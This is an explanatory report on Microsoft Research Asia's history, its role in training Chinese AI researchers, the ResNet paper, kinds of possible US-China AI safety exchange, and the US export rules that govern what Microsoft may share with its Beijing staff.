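# Microsoft Research Asia: a US company's AI lab in China under export controls, and what it shows about AI safety exchange

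## What is Microsoft Research Asia, and what would an AI safety exchange be?

Microsoft Research Asia is the Asian arm of Microsoft Research, Microsoft's division for long-term computer science research. It opened in Beijing in 1998 and became one of the most important AI labs in the world. It now also has sites in Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore. Its researchers in China work for an American employer, with American colleagues, in a field that the US and Chinese governments now treat as a matter of national security.

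### Founding and research

Microsoft announced the lab in Beijing on 4 November 1998, in front of Chinese officials and leaders of Chinese research institutions, and planned to spend about $80 million on it over six years (Microsoft, 1998). It was the company's second research lab outside the United States, after one in Cambridge, England. The Beijing lab's first head was Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born specialist in speech recognition who had joined Microsoft that July. The lab was to start work in January 1999 on speech recognition and other ways of making computers easier to use (Microsoft, 1998).

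Microsoft opened the lab to gain customers and scientists. Microsoft (1998) openly presented it as the latest step in a six-year effort to invest in the personal computer market in China, which many people expected to become the most important software market in the world. The interest in scientists lasted longer. Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder who appointed Lee, called the lab an opportunity to tap China's "deep pool of intellectual talent". That phrase comes from a January 2024 New York Times article by Weise, Metz and McCabe, which is still the fullest press account of the lab's position. A blog reproduces the article, credited to tech4sn, as *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China*.

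Researchers in Beijing got the same instructions as those at Microsoft's other labs. They could follow their interests as long as the work might advance computing in the next five to ten years, according to Microsoft's *Maturing Fast* (2003), written for the lab's fifth anniversary. By October 2001, about 100 researchers worked there under Lee's successor, Ya-Qin Zhang (Microsoft, 2001). The lab was then still called Microsoft Research China. It took its present name the same year, according to Microsoft's timeline of its offices in China.

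The lab's early work on speech, computer vision and natural language laid the groundwork for much of modern AI, and many of the people who did it later took senior jobs at Chinese technology companies. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* lists five current research areas: computing fundamentals, intelligent interactions, multi-modal perception and communication (systems that handle images and sound as well as text), AI for industry and science, and AI and society. Most of what could be called safety research would fall under AI and society.

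The lab publishes research, and Microsoft Research runs a regular Chinese-language round-up of its new results, with links to the papers and, in some cases, the code. The issue of 4 January 2024 covered mathematical reasoning in language models, a model of gene expression, and a method for estimating in near-real time how much carbon the ocean absorbs. Anyone can read this work, including competitors in either country, so a fair part of what the lab knows was never confined to Microsoft.

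### Who runs it, where it is, and how big it is

Microsoft Research Asia's managing director is Lidong Zhou. He took over from Hsiao-Wuen Hon, who had run the lab for 14 years. The lab announced at the time that Zhou would be responsible for research in both Beijing and Shanghai. Its main page, last revised in May 2026, lists Baining Guo as his deputy and Furu Wei as chief scientist.

That page gives addresses for five sites: Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore. The lab also counts staff in Hong Kong but lists no address there. Its presence in the city looks recent, since a November 2025 vacancy in Microsoft Research's *Asia-Pacific* feed described the lab as then expanding there. The Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore sites are also recent. In June 2023, JW Insights' *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada* cited a Financial Times report that Microsoft was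 creating the Vancouver lab, amid growing political tension. Tokyo followed in November 2024. Singapore opened in July 2025 with support from the Singapore Economic Development Board and was the lab's first site in Southeast Asia, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Microsoft Research Asia launches Singapore Lab to drive AI innovation* (2025). It was still running a year later, when Microsoft Research published *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026).

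Accounts of the New York Times article differ on whether the Beijing lab has 200 people or 800. In the text that tech4sn reproduces, the reporters wrote that US officials had asked Microsoft whether keeping "a 200-person advanced technologies lab in China" was tenable. That text carries no correction notice, so the origin of the 800 figure is unclear. Somebody may have counted students and visiting academics, whom the lab has at times hosted in numbers close to those of its own staff. Two hundred is the best available figure, but it should be cited with its date because there is no good newer one. The lab's page names well over eighty people across all its sites and gives no total.

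### What the lab is not

Benzinga reported that Microsoft had about 10,000 employees in China at around the time of the New York Times article, which would make the Beijing lab about 2 percent of the company's workforce there. News about the rest of that workforce is regularly mistaken for news about the lab, and it will mislead a reader who wants to know whether research still crosses the border.

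The lab is separate from Microsoft's product engineering in Asia, though both belong to the Microsoft Asia-Pacific R&D Group. Zhou is also the group's chief scientist. On 28 September 2026, Microsoft appointed Zhang Qi, who runs its engineering institute in Asia, as the group's new chairman, according to Caijing's *微软亚太研发集团主席换届 张祺博士接任* (2026). Zhang made his career in products such as Bing, Microsoft 365 and Copilot, and a search-advertising team he founded brought in more than $10 billion over nine years. The institute works with the lab to turn research into products, but Caijing mentioned no change at the lab. An older list of managers, Microsoft's *管理团队*, names separate heads for the lab, the engineering institute and the China cloud and AI division.

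The engineers who work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, are also separate from the research lab. Yicai's *Relocation of Microsoft's Chinese AI Team Won't Impact Related Operations in China* described how, in May 2024, about 100 employees received emails asking whether they would move abroad. Some of them worked on Azure Machine Learning, a cloud product whose name could be mistaken for a research lab's. Feng (2026), in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs*, reported estimates that the layoffs of June 2026 eliminated 200 to 400 Azure jobs in Beijing and Shanghai, in at least the third round of cuts in two years. The upper estimate is twice the headcount of the whole Beijing lab. Feng placed the cuts in the context of tightening rules on data in both countries. Such rules affect people who run a cloud service much more than people who write papers.

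Chinese customers who buy Microsoft's cloud inside mainland China mostly deal with neither group. A Chinese data-centre company, 21Vianet, runs that service under licence, separately from the Azure that Microsoft operates elsewhere. Arguments over who can see these customers' data are therefore about 21Vianet's service, which the lab has no part in running.

The IoT and AI Insider Lab in Shanghai had the most misleading name. It developed technology for AI and the "internet of things" (machines and household devices that connect to a network), and Microsoft closed it early in 2025, according to Fidelity's *Microsoft venture Wicresoft to halt China operations, lay off staff, report says* from that April. "Microsoft closes Shanghai AI lab" accurately describes that event, but it could be mistaken for news about Microsoft Research Asia's separate Shanghai site, whose address was still on Microsoft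 Research Asia's page in May 2026.

This is part of a wider commercial retreat. *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cites corporate filings showing that Microsoft has shut at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in China in five years. Critics of the company tend to group its commercial, research and engineering presence together as one large exposure, as *Microsoft in China*, a consultancy's report on the national security risk, does. That is reasonable if the worry is Microsoft's dependence on Beijing. But the lab is much better evidence than the sales offices or cloud engineers of whether scientific knowledge can pass between the two countries.

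### Six kinds of AI safety exchange

AI safety exchange happens when knowledge about preventing harm from AI passes between US and Chinese companies. The harm may come from a person misusing a model, or from a model failing or pursuing something its makers did not intend. The definition excludes talks between governments. It also excludes distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, because distillation mainly passes on ability. Safety knowledge can pass between companies in six ways.

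1. Published research. A company puts a paper, and perhaps the code, where everyone can read it. If the lab posts a method for making language models respect human values, engineers at Alibaba and at OpenAI can try it on the same afternoon.

2. Joint research. Scientists from both sides plan a study together and see each other's unfinished work. The lab took a step in this direction with Microsoft Research's *2024 MSR Asia TAB Workshop* (2024), which was to bring its own and outside researchers together on "Societal AI", the study of what AI does to society and how to govern it. A study that the participants then ran together would be the thing itself.

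3. Shared tests and evaluation methods. Suppose a US company has a set of questions for checking whether a model will help somebody make a nerve agent, with rules for grading the answers. It gives both to a Chinese company. Each can now test its own model and compare scores, and neither has to show the other the model.

4. Private reports of incidents or model flaws. Engineers at a Chinese company might find that a certain string of characters makes an American model drop its refusals, and write to its maker before they tell anybody else. Software companies have long dealt with security holes in this way.

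5. Access to an unreleased model for testing. Small teams at Microsoft had the use of GPT-4 before OpenAI, a separate company, released it; researchers in China were not allowed on those teams, according to the article that tech4sn reproduces. A safety exchange of this kind would give a Chinese company's testers such early access, for the purpose of finding what is dangerous in the model while its maker can still fix it.

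6. Staff exchange. A safety engineer from a Chinese company spends six months at an American one, or the reverse. Within Microsoft something milder is routine. In August 2025 the lab's Social Computing Group in Beijing, which works on aligning language models with human values, advertised for a full-time intern through Microsoft Research.

These require very different amounts of trust. A published paper requires none, since its authors have already accepted that anybody may use it. A private test loses much of its value if it leaks, because a developer can train a model on the questions. A report of a flaw shows attackers how to exploit it until it is fixed. Early access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, lets the tester see what a rival is about to sell. A visiting engineer takes home knowledge that nobody chose to share.

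Even with a list, the word "safety" is difficult to apply because safety work can have other uses. Someone who reads the nerve-agent test can learn which questions an expert considers revealing. Techniques that make a model follow its user's intentions make it both safer and a better product. An official deciding whether to let something across the border will look at what the recipient could do with it, and may give little weight to the sender's good purpose. So it makes more sense to ask about each of the six separately than to ask whether "safety cooperation" is allowed.

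### The question, and why the lab bears on it

Microsoft Research Asia regularly moves AI knowledge across the US-China border inside one company. Its record is therefore indirect evidence of how much separate US and Chinese companies could share about making AI safe, within what the law allows and both governments would tolerate.

The lab is only indirect evidence about an exchange between companies, for two reasons that have opposite implications. First, Microsoft owns both sides. It hires the people in Beijing, decides which projects they may join, and can cut off their access to a system if it becomes nervous. Two competitors would have no such control over each other, and each would have to worry about what the other did with the information. Sharing within Microsoft has been easier in this respect, so anything that has proved too risky even there should look doubtful between rivals.

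The other difference, in purpose and scale, may instead favor a safety exchange. The lab does general AI research, mostly to make systems more capable, and has a large permanent staff working every day. A safety exchange could be far smaller, such as a set of test questions shared twice a year or an address for reporting flaws. Governments that worry about a 200-person laboratory might not object to that. If they have tolerated the laboratory since 1998, some narrower kinds of exchange may be easier to arrange than overall relations between the two countries would suggest.

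## How did the lab train China's AI researchers, and who gained?

Thousands of young computer scientists, most of them Chinese, learned to do research at Microsoft Research Asia, and nearly all of them then went to work elsewhere. Some joined American companies, and others founded or ran a good part of China's technology industry.

Chinese journalists call the lab a Whampoa Academy, after the military school that opened near Guangzhou in 1924. Wang's (2016) long history of the lab for the Chinese magazine People was titled *The Whampoa Academy of China's Internet*, and Synced's *Microsoft Research Asia* (2019) applied the comparison to AI in particular. The comparison fits quite well, because Whampoa had foreign support, in the form of Soviet money and advisers, and its graduates ended up on opposing sides as Nationalist and Communist officers.

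### What the lab taught

Before 2000, Chinese scholars published fewer than 15 papers a year at the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional body, which Wang puts at under 0.5 percent of the total. Kai-Fu Lee responded by bringing back nearly 20 Chinese scientists from overseas within about a year and putting new PhDs from Chinese universities to work under them. Harry Shum, a graphics researcher who later ran the lab, read the recruits' theses and told a colleague that he had wanted to cry. The students were excellent, but their papers were terrible, with long opening passages that never reached the point and too little analysis of the experiments.

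Senior staff dealt with this by supervising closely. One paper might go through dozens of revisions. Zhang Hongjiang, who led the multimedia group, heard a weekly report from one of his junior researchers, and swore at a student who had accepted all his edits in Word without reading them. Ya-Qin Zhang, the lab's second head, told researchers to publish only in the top international conferences and journals, because he did not want them chasing the citation counts that Chinese universities rewarded. The results came fast. Shum's group got its first paper into SIGGRAPH, the leading graphics conference, in 2000. By 2005 the lab had nine papers there in one year, about a tenth of the programme.

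The recruits learned which problems were worth a year of work, how to test an idea honestly, and how to write it up for strangers. Very little of what they learned was technology such as designs or code. People rarely pick up these research skills from published papers, and they take them to their next job.

### Internships, joint doctorates and fellowships

Internships reached the most people. In 2004 the lab had 200 university interns alongside 150 full-time researchers. Microsoft Research Asia's *"Stars of Tomorrow" Internship Program* now advertises more than 400 places a year and lists students from over 300 universities in more than 20 countries. Interns work in the research groups and get training in research, programming and career planning.

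The joint doctorates took far fewer students and kept them much longer. According to Southeast University's brochure for the scheme (2022), supervisors from the university and the lab together choose students in their third undergraduate year. In the fourth year the students move to the lab, where they start research under a Microsoft mentor and write their graduation theses. They return to the university for a year of doctoral courses, then do research under both supervisors. They spend three or four years of the doctorate at the lab, so a student could be there for four or five years in all, including the final undergraduate year, and still graduate from a Chinese university. edu.cn's *HKUST, Microsoft to launch PhD joint scheme on computer science* (2005) describes much the same arrangement with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

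Few students got in. Xi'an Jiaotong University (2016) invited applications for two to four places. It warned that the lab and the university would admit at most two students, and possibly none, after a summer and a full year of interning. It wanted people good at mathematics, programming and English, and promised not to select by class rank.

The Chinese state was a partner in some of this training. The Xi'an scheme belonged to a programme that grew out of a Ministry of Education experimental class, which the lab ran with the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). USTC also built a ministry "key laboratory" with Microsoft's researchers, and says they jointly trained 57 doctoral students. Other students in the 2016 programme came from Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology, which have close ties to China's defence industry. The lab later stopped taking interns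 from universities with such ties.

The lab gave fellowships to doctoral students who stayed at their own universities. Each fellow received $10,000, a senior researcher as a mentor until graduation, and the chance of an internship in Beijing. The scheme covers Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as mainland China, so its total is a poor measure of its reach in mainland China.

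Academics also came to the lab. Its alumni association counts former visiting scholars as members, just as it does staff and interns. The fellowship rules let the lab invite a fellow's supervisor into joint projects, and several of the lab's early researchers had given up university teaching posts to join. Shum, in turn, supervised doctoral students at Tsinghua University while he was a Microsoft executive.

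The training has continued under export controls. Since 2020 the lab has run StarBridge, which offers 6-to-12-month research posts to students who have put off further study. The lab's call for the 2025–26 round offered posts in Beijing and Shanghai to Chinese nationals only. One early participant thanked the scheme for taking in students who could not get to the United States because of the pandemic. Another went on to a doctorate in Munich.

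### How many people passed through

The published counts cover different groups.

| Date | Count | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | More than 4,800 | Chinese interns since 1998 | Wang |
| 2018 | About 7,000 | All alumni | Microsoft Research |
| 2019 | More than 500 interns, 20 PhDs and 20 postdocs | Probably the language group alone | Synced |
| 2022 | 452 | Fellows across the Asia-Pacific region since 1999 | Microsoft Research Asia |
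| 2022 | More than 200 | Joint doctoral students from 14 Chinese universities since 1998 | Southeast University |

The 2018 total comes from Microsoft Research's anniversary article *Growing a generation of computer scientists*. If the lab has filled 400 internships a year since then, it would now have around 10,000 alumni. This is only an extrapolation, and the lab cannot have filled 400 a year throughout its history, because that would have produced 7,200 interns by 2016, 50% more than Wang's figure for Chinese interns.

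Zhou Ming, who led the lab's natural language group, told Wang's magazine that his group alone had trained more than 500 students. Wang separately counted a different group of more than 500 former interns at large Chinese technology companies, and over 100 more people teaching at leading Chinese universities. Wang's two groups together make up roughly one intern in eight. The rest may have gone to start-ups, moved abroad or left the field. Accounts of what the lab did for China are therefore based on a few hundred careers, most of them unusually successful.

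### Where the alumni went

The best-known early departure was Wang Jian, who left for Alibaba in 2008 and built its cloud computing business. By 2016, Ya-Qin Zhang was president of Baidu, Zhang Hongjiang was chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, and Lin Bin, another alumnus, was president of the phone maker Xiaomi. In its story about Microsoft's retreat from China, Reuters reported that lab alumni were among the senior leaders of SenseTime, a computer vision company, and DeepSeek, which develops language models, but it did not name them.

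Several people who worked with the researcher Zhang Lei at the lab later founded companies. Leiphone's *我所知道的张磊* (2026), an admiring profile of Zhang, describes how in 2002 he and a few interns beat a better-known team inside the lab to build face detection for Windows. Zhu Long, who worked on it, later founded Yitu, a face recognition company that sells to the security industry. Wang Changhu, another of Zhang's colleagues, later directed ByteDance's AI lab and then started a video-generation company. Colin Huang, who founded the online shopping company Pinduoduo, was also one of Zhang's interns.

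Huang is a good reason to be careful with alumni lists. He was a fourth-year undergraduate who worked on finding images and spotting duplicates, and it is hard to see how that led to a shopping business more than a decade later. Baining Guo, now the lab's deputy head, said in 2018 that by some accounts over half of China's technology leaders came from the lab. If so, that must include many people like Huang, whose work there had little apparent connection to their later success.

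Others went to institutes backed by the Chinese state. The alumni association lists Zhang Hongjiang as chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Ya-Qin Zhang as head of an AI institute at Tsinghua, and Shum as chairman of a digital economy institute in Shenzhen, though these posts may have changed. Tie-Yan Liu, a former assistant managing director of the lab, is president of Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. Some of these men also take part in AI safety dialogues with Western scientists.

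The former employees Wang interviewed mostly said they left because their work had come to feel less relevant. Zhang Hongjiang was working on Microsoft's messaging and search products around 2010, when Chinese users were choosing Tencent's QQ and Baidu instead. He came to feel that his work was adding to Microsoft's profit without bringing anything new to China. Ya-Qin Zhang thought Microsoft had missed its chance to lead the mobile internet. Chinese companies gained these people partly because Microsoft was losing to them in the market, and restricting research would not have changed that.

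### The ResNet paper

The clearest case is *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, a December 2015 paper usually called ResNet. Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun wrote it while working or interning at the Beijing lab.

They were trying to make neural networks deeper. A neural network passes data through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. More layers should allow subtler distinctions, but past a certain depth the networks got worse, even on the images they had trained on. In one of the paper's tests, a plain network with 56 layers made more errors on its training images than one with 20. The extra layers could have avoided adding errors by passing the data along unchanged, but ordinary training did not produce even that solution.

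The team's remedy was the skip connection, which adds the input of a block of layers to what those layers compute. If the input is *x* and the layers compute *F(x)*, the block's output is *F(x) + x*. The layers then have to learn only the difference between the input and the desired output, which is the "residual" in the paper's title. Where no change is needed, they can learn to output zero, and the input passes through intact. Skip connections also give the error signal that adjusts the layers during training a direct route back to the early layers, so it fades less on the way. With them the team trained a network of 152 layers, when leading image networks of the year before had about 20.

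In *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (MacroPolo, 2019), Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology, traced who gained from the ResNet paper. By his count, researchers had cited it 25,256 times by July 2019, more than any other paper in any academic field since 2014. DeepMind used its technique in AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself to play Go better than any human. The paper was easy to build on because it made one small addition to a method that everyone already used, and Sheehan did not take the citations as proof that the four researchers who wrote it were the best in the world.

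All four authors had studied at Chinese universities, and Sheehan found no sign that any of them had lived or worked outside China before the paper (He took his doctorate in Hong Kong). All four had left the lab by 2019:

- Kaiming He, the lead author, joined Facebook's AI research lab in California in 2016.
- Xiangyu Zhang went to Megvii, a Chinese face recognition company.
- Jian Sun also went to Megvii and became its chief scientist.
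- Shaoqing Ren founded Momenta, a Beijing company that develops self-driving cars, with two other alumni of the lab.

In October 2019 the US government put Megvii on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that is usually refused, citing the company's part in surveillance in Xinjiang. Two of the four researchers who wrote Microsoft's most influential paper were working for Megvii at the time.

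### Who gained

Sheehan thought that the whole field gained from ResNet, for good and ill, because the authors put it online as soon as they had won that year's ImageNet contest in image recognition. Microsoft's head start over its competitors was therefore short. The company probably gained more in reputation, since the paper made the lab more attractive to the next group of graduates. The lead author went to Facebook. Two of the others went to Megvii, which also benefited the Chinese security agencies that buy its products, and Ren went into China's self-driving industry.

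He judged that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never opened the lab in 1998. But hardly anybody in Washington was worried about Chinese AI at the time, so policymakers never faced a choice about whether the lab should open.

Sheehan's other scenario, in which the US government forced Microsoft to close the lab in 2012, is closer to a real decision. Kaiming He and Sun had by then worked together for three years. They might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle and published ResNet there, and Sun might then have stayed with American employers. Or they might have gone to Baidu, which opened an institute for deep learning in 2013, or to a Chinese university, and would probably still have published openly. The worst outcome for everyone else would have been if they had done the work in a government or military laboratory that kept it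 secret. Sheehan did not choose between these outcomes, but called for better data on where researchers go and for narrow restrictions rather than broad ones.

The two scenarios suggest, though he did not quite say so, that the lab mattered most to China when it had no local rival, and that this period was ending by 2012. Closing the lab then would not have brought back the people it had already trained, and its remaining staff could have chosen among good Chinese employers. In most versions of events, the idea would have become public anyway. A closure would mainly have changed who employed the authors afterwards, and it could easily have sent more of them to Chinese companies.

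Critics of the lab can accept all this and still say that an American company built up a rival's industry. Sheehan's judgement about 1998 and the example of Megvii both strongly support them. Their worry in 2019 was partly military. *Microsoft's work with Chinese military university raises eyebrows* (2019), an AFP report, found that the lab's researchers had written at least three papers in a year with scholars at the National University of Defence Technology, which China's Central Military Commission oversees.

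Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI who translated Wang's history of the lab into English, objected to the reports of that spring. He restated his case about three years later in an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, *Microsoft Research Asia Stops Recruiting Interns from Chinese Universities*. Ding agreed that ties between American companies and the Chinese military deserve scrutiny, but he complained that the reports did not link to the papers in question, so readers could not judge them, and that they ignored what the United States gets in return. He argued that access to networks like the lab benefits American national security, and that some leakage comes with that access.

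Ding asserted that benefit without measuring it, but there is some evidence for it. MacroPolo's *The Talent* found that nearly half of the Chinese-university students who won the lab's fellowships in 2009 and 2010 later worked overseas. Kaiming He went to California. A comment that Ding translated also suggests that shutting students out does not keep them out of AI. The writer, a student at a university on the Entity List, said that Huawei hired the most graduates from the university, followed by military units and state-owned companies, and that the list affected none of these employers.

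On the evidence, both sides are right about different periods. The critics' case is strongest for the lab's first decade or so, when China had few other places to learn this work, and nothing can undo that now. Ding's case is stronger today because if Chinese graduates couldn't work for Microsoft, they would have plenty of other offers. The United States would lose its access, and China would lose much less than it would have in 1998.

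### Where top Chinese researchers work now

In the Carnegie Endowment study *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers who had studied in China as undergraduates and were working at US institutions in 2019. All had papers that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models.

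This finding weakens the fear that Chinese researchers learn their skills in America and then take them home. It is less useful for understanding the lab, whose trainees mostly learned their skills in China. The study starts with people already at US institutions, so it would miss an intern who went straight from the Beijing lab to Megvii. It also does not cover the lab separately or make clear whether someone who worked for Microsoft in Beijing would have counted as being at an American or a Chinese institution. With only 100 people in the group, that choice could affect the results.

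In the same study, the share of authors who came from China rose from 29 percent to nearly half between the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang think that more of the best Chinese researchers are never leaving China, though they warn that the data are limited. An American company that wants to work with the researchers who stay has to do so in China.

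## What do US export rules let Microsoft share with its own staff in China?

Microsoft already employs some of those researchers in Beijing, but US export law has no exemption for sending things to one's own staff. As of December 2026, Microsoft can still lawfully email its Beijing researchers most of the AI research that their American colleagues write, published or not, but it needs a licence to ship them advanced AI chips. The law is less settled on remote use of chips in third countries and on the weights of unreleased models (weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves).

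The relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means only the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the regulations and decides on licences.

### When sharing with a colleague is an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (August 2026 version) defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. This includes transfers within a company. *532 Export Licenses*, a page of the US Postal Service's mailing manual, counts goods sent to a wholly owned foreign subsidiary as exports, along with technology sent by email or shared in a phone call. A Microsoft engineer in the United States who explains an unpublished chip design to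 a Beijing colleague on a video call is exporting it.

The regulations also cover everything located in the United States, including work that began in Beijing. If a Beijing researcher stores an unpublished method on a server in Redmond, an American colleague who sends it back is exporting it. If the lab's Tokyo researchers pass American technology on to Beijing, that is a reexport, which can also need a licence.

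Giving a Beijing colleague the means to read encrypted files needs the same permission as sending the files unencrypted. Sending end-to-end encrypted files is not by itself an export, unless the sender deliberately stores them in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

When an engineer in Redmond shows technology or source code to a Chinese colleague there, the disclosure also counts as an export to China, which the regulations call a deemed export. Technology can be disclosed in conversation or by letting someone look at equipment closely enough to learn how it works. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, justify close checks on foreign staff on the ground that there is "no more effective way of disclosing sensitive technical information"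 than working side by side in a laboratory.

A deemed reexport is the same kind of disclosure in a third country. If a Canadian engineer at the lab's Vancouver site explains American technology to a Chinese national there, that legally counts as sending the technology to China.

For both rules, the Bureau goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, not their birthplace, and it exempts people with US green cards. A Chinese researcher in Vancouver on a work permit therefore counts as Chinese, but counts as Canadian after becoming a permanent resident of Canada. Even before that, the Vancouver site can share some controlled technology with permanent, regular employees if it meets certain conditions. One way to qualify is to screen them for substantive contacts in China, but the Bureau presumes that an employee with such contacts poses a risk. This route is therefore difficult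 to use for somebody who spent years at the Beijing lab and still works with people there.

A company needs a licence for a deemed export only if it would need one to send the same technology to the person's country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), the company applies for one person at a time. It submits a CV that explains every gap, a list of publications, details of any military service, and a plan for keeping the technology from colleagues who have no licence. The Bureau's policy is to approve the application unless it sees an unacceptable risk that the technology will end up with the wrong people. Most of the lab's research needs no licence for China, so the company doesn't have to apply.

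### What needs a licence

*A Frequently Asked Questions Guide to Export Licensing Requirements*, a Commerce Department brochure for new exporters, says that whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what they will use it for. For research, the first question is whether the regulations apply at all.

US export rules do not apply to published information, with a few exceptions, such as some encryption software. Posting a paper on a public website counts as publishing it. A manuscript counts as published even before it is public if its authors send it to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers and intend it to become public on acceptance. Microsoft's American researchers can therefore send a draft conference paper to co-authors in Beijing.

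Unpublished results are also exempt if they come from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Companies can do such research as well as universities. The exemption does not extend to controlled technology that researchers are given to do the work.

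The exemption ends if the company decides to keep a result to itself. A training method could be exempt while its inventors are writing it up for a conference, then become subject to the regulations once a manager reserves it for a product.

It is unclear how much of Microsoft's research meets this definition. Its researchers usually publish, and the regulations let a company briefly delay a paper to protect a patent. That allowance doesn't cover a general review in which managers can stop a paper for commercial reasons. If Microsoft's reviewers have that power, its researchers are arguably not free to publish, and their results would be exempt only once the reviewers had cleared them.

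If research is not exempt, the next step is to check the Commerce Control List, the department's catalogue of items that need licences for some destinations. Ordinary unpublished AI research is not on it. No entry names methods for training language models, tests of how they behave, or techniques for making them follow instructions. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list are labelled EAR99 and can usually go to China without a licence. This makes the uncertainty over fundamental research less important, because a paper that fails to qualify for the exemption will normally be EAR99, and Microsoft can still send it to Beijing.

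AI labs do handle some listed technology. The list covers designs for advanced chips and high-performance computers, much encryption technology, and technology related to nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. Safety research can involve weapons-related technology, because a report on whether a model helps people make a nerve agent may contain some correct instructions.

Even EAR99 information needs a licence if it goes to an organisation on the Entity List. The Beijing lab is not on the list, but people who work there may have a second employer that is. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an Indian researcher who joins an American company. Only the ordinary rules for India apply if the researcher used to work for a listed organisation, but if the researcher is on sabbatical from it, anything the company shares with them counts as going to that organisation.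 The company then needs a licence even for technology it could freely send to India. The same reasoning would apply to an academic visiting the Beijing lab while on leave from Beihang University, which is on the list. It is less clear whether it applies to an intern who is only a student at Beihang, since a student is not an employee, and that uncertainty gives a cautious company a reason to turn such interns away.

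The intended use can also trigger a licence requirement, and these rules restrict what Americans do as well as what they send. US persons, who include American citizens and green-card holders wherever they live, need permission to support work on nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and some kinds of military intelligence. In October 2022 the Bureau extended this to helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. These limits apply to an American citizen who works at the Beijing lab, even on a project that uses no American technology. They do not cover general AI research unless the American knows that it is for one of these purposes.

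### Chips, cloud computing and model weights

Several rules that affect AI labs have changed in the past two years, and the government has withdrawn or suspended some of them.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced-chip controls (October 2022, with later revisions) | In force |
| Licence requirement for model weights (January 2025) | Never enforced; removed on 19 November 2026 |
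| Extension of the Entity List to affiliates (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely (November 2026) | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The chip controls are the oldest. The Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them in October 2022 (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China to stay under the original limits, and to chips going to Chinese companies' offices in other countries. The Bureau made further changes in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Microsoft needs a licence to send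 a restricted chip to its own lab in Beijing, just as it would to send one to Baidu.

For many years, researchers and companies in China could lawfully rent time over the internet on chips they were not allowed to buy. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the regulations. The Bureau reaffirmed that opinion in 2014.

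The Bureau began to narrow this opening in May 2025 with new guidance. Suppliers may need a licence to provide chips to a cloud company if they know that it will use them to train AI models for Chinese companies and that those models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance also applied the limits on US persons to such training. It did not cover Chinese companies training ordinary commercial models.

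The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) goes much further, because it applies whether or not the purpose is military. Since 19 November, anyone who exports restricted chips, or moves them within or between foreign countries, has needed a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or nearly four for each of the 200 or so people at the Beijing lab. Linked data centres count together, so a supplier cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them.

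Data centres that were already supplying more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau will consider applications case by case, and it has exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal contestable, so lawyers may keep arguing about what was lawful before November.

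The US government introduced an export control on model weights and later removed it. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to almost anywhere. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations whose developers had not published the weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations. The August 2026 version still included a provision extending the control to weights produced abroad with American chips. The Bureau deleted the entry for model weights in November 2026, 18 months after the Trump administration's announcement, in the same rule that restricted remote access.

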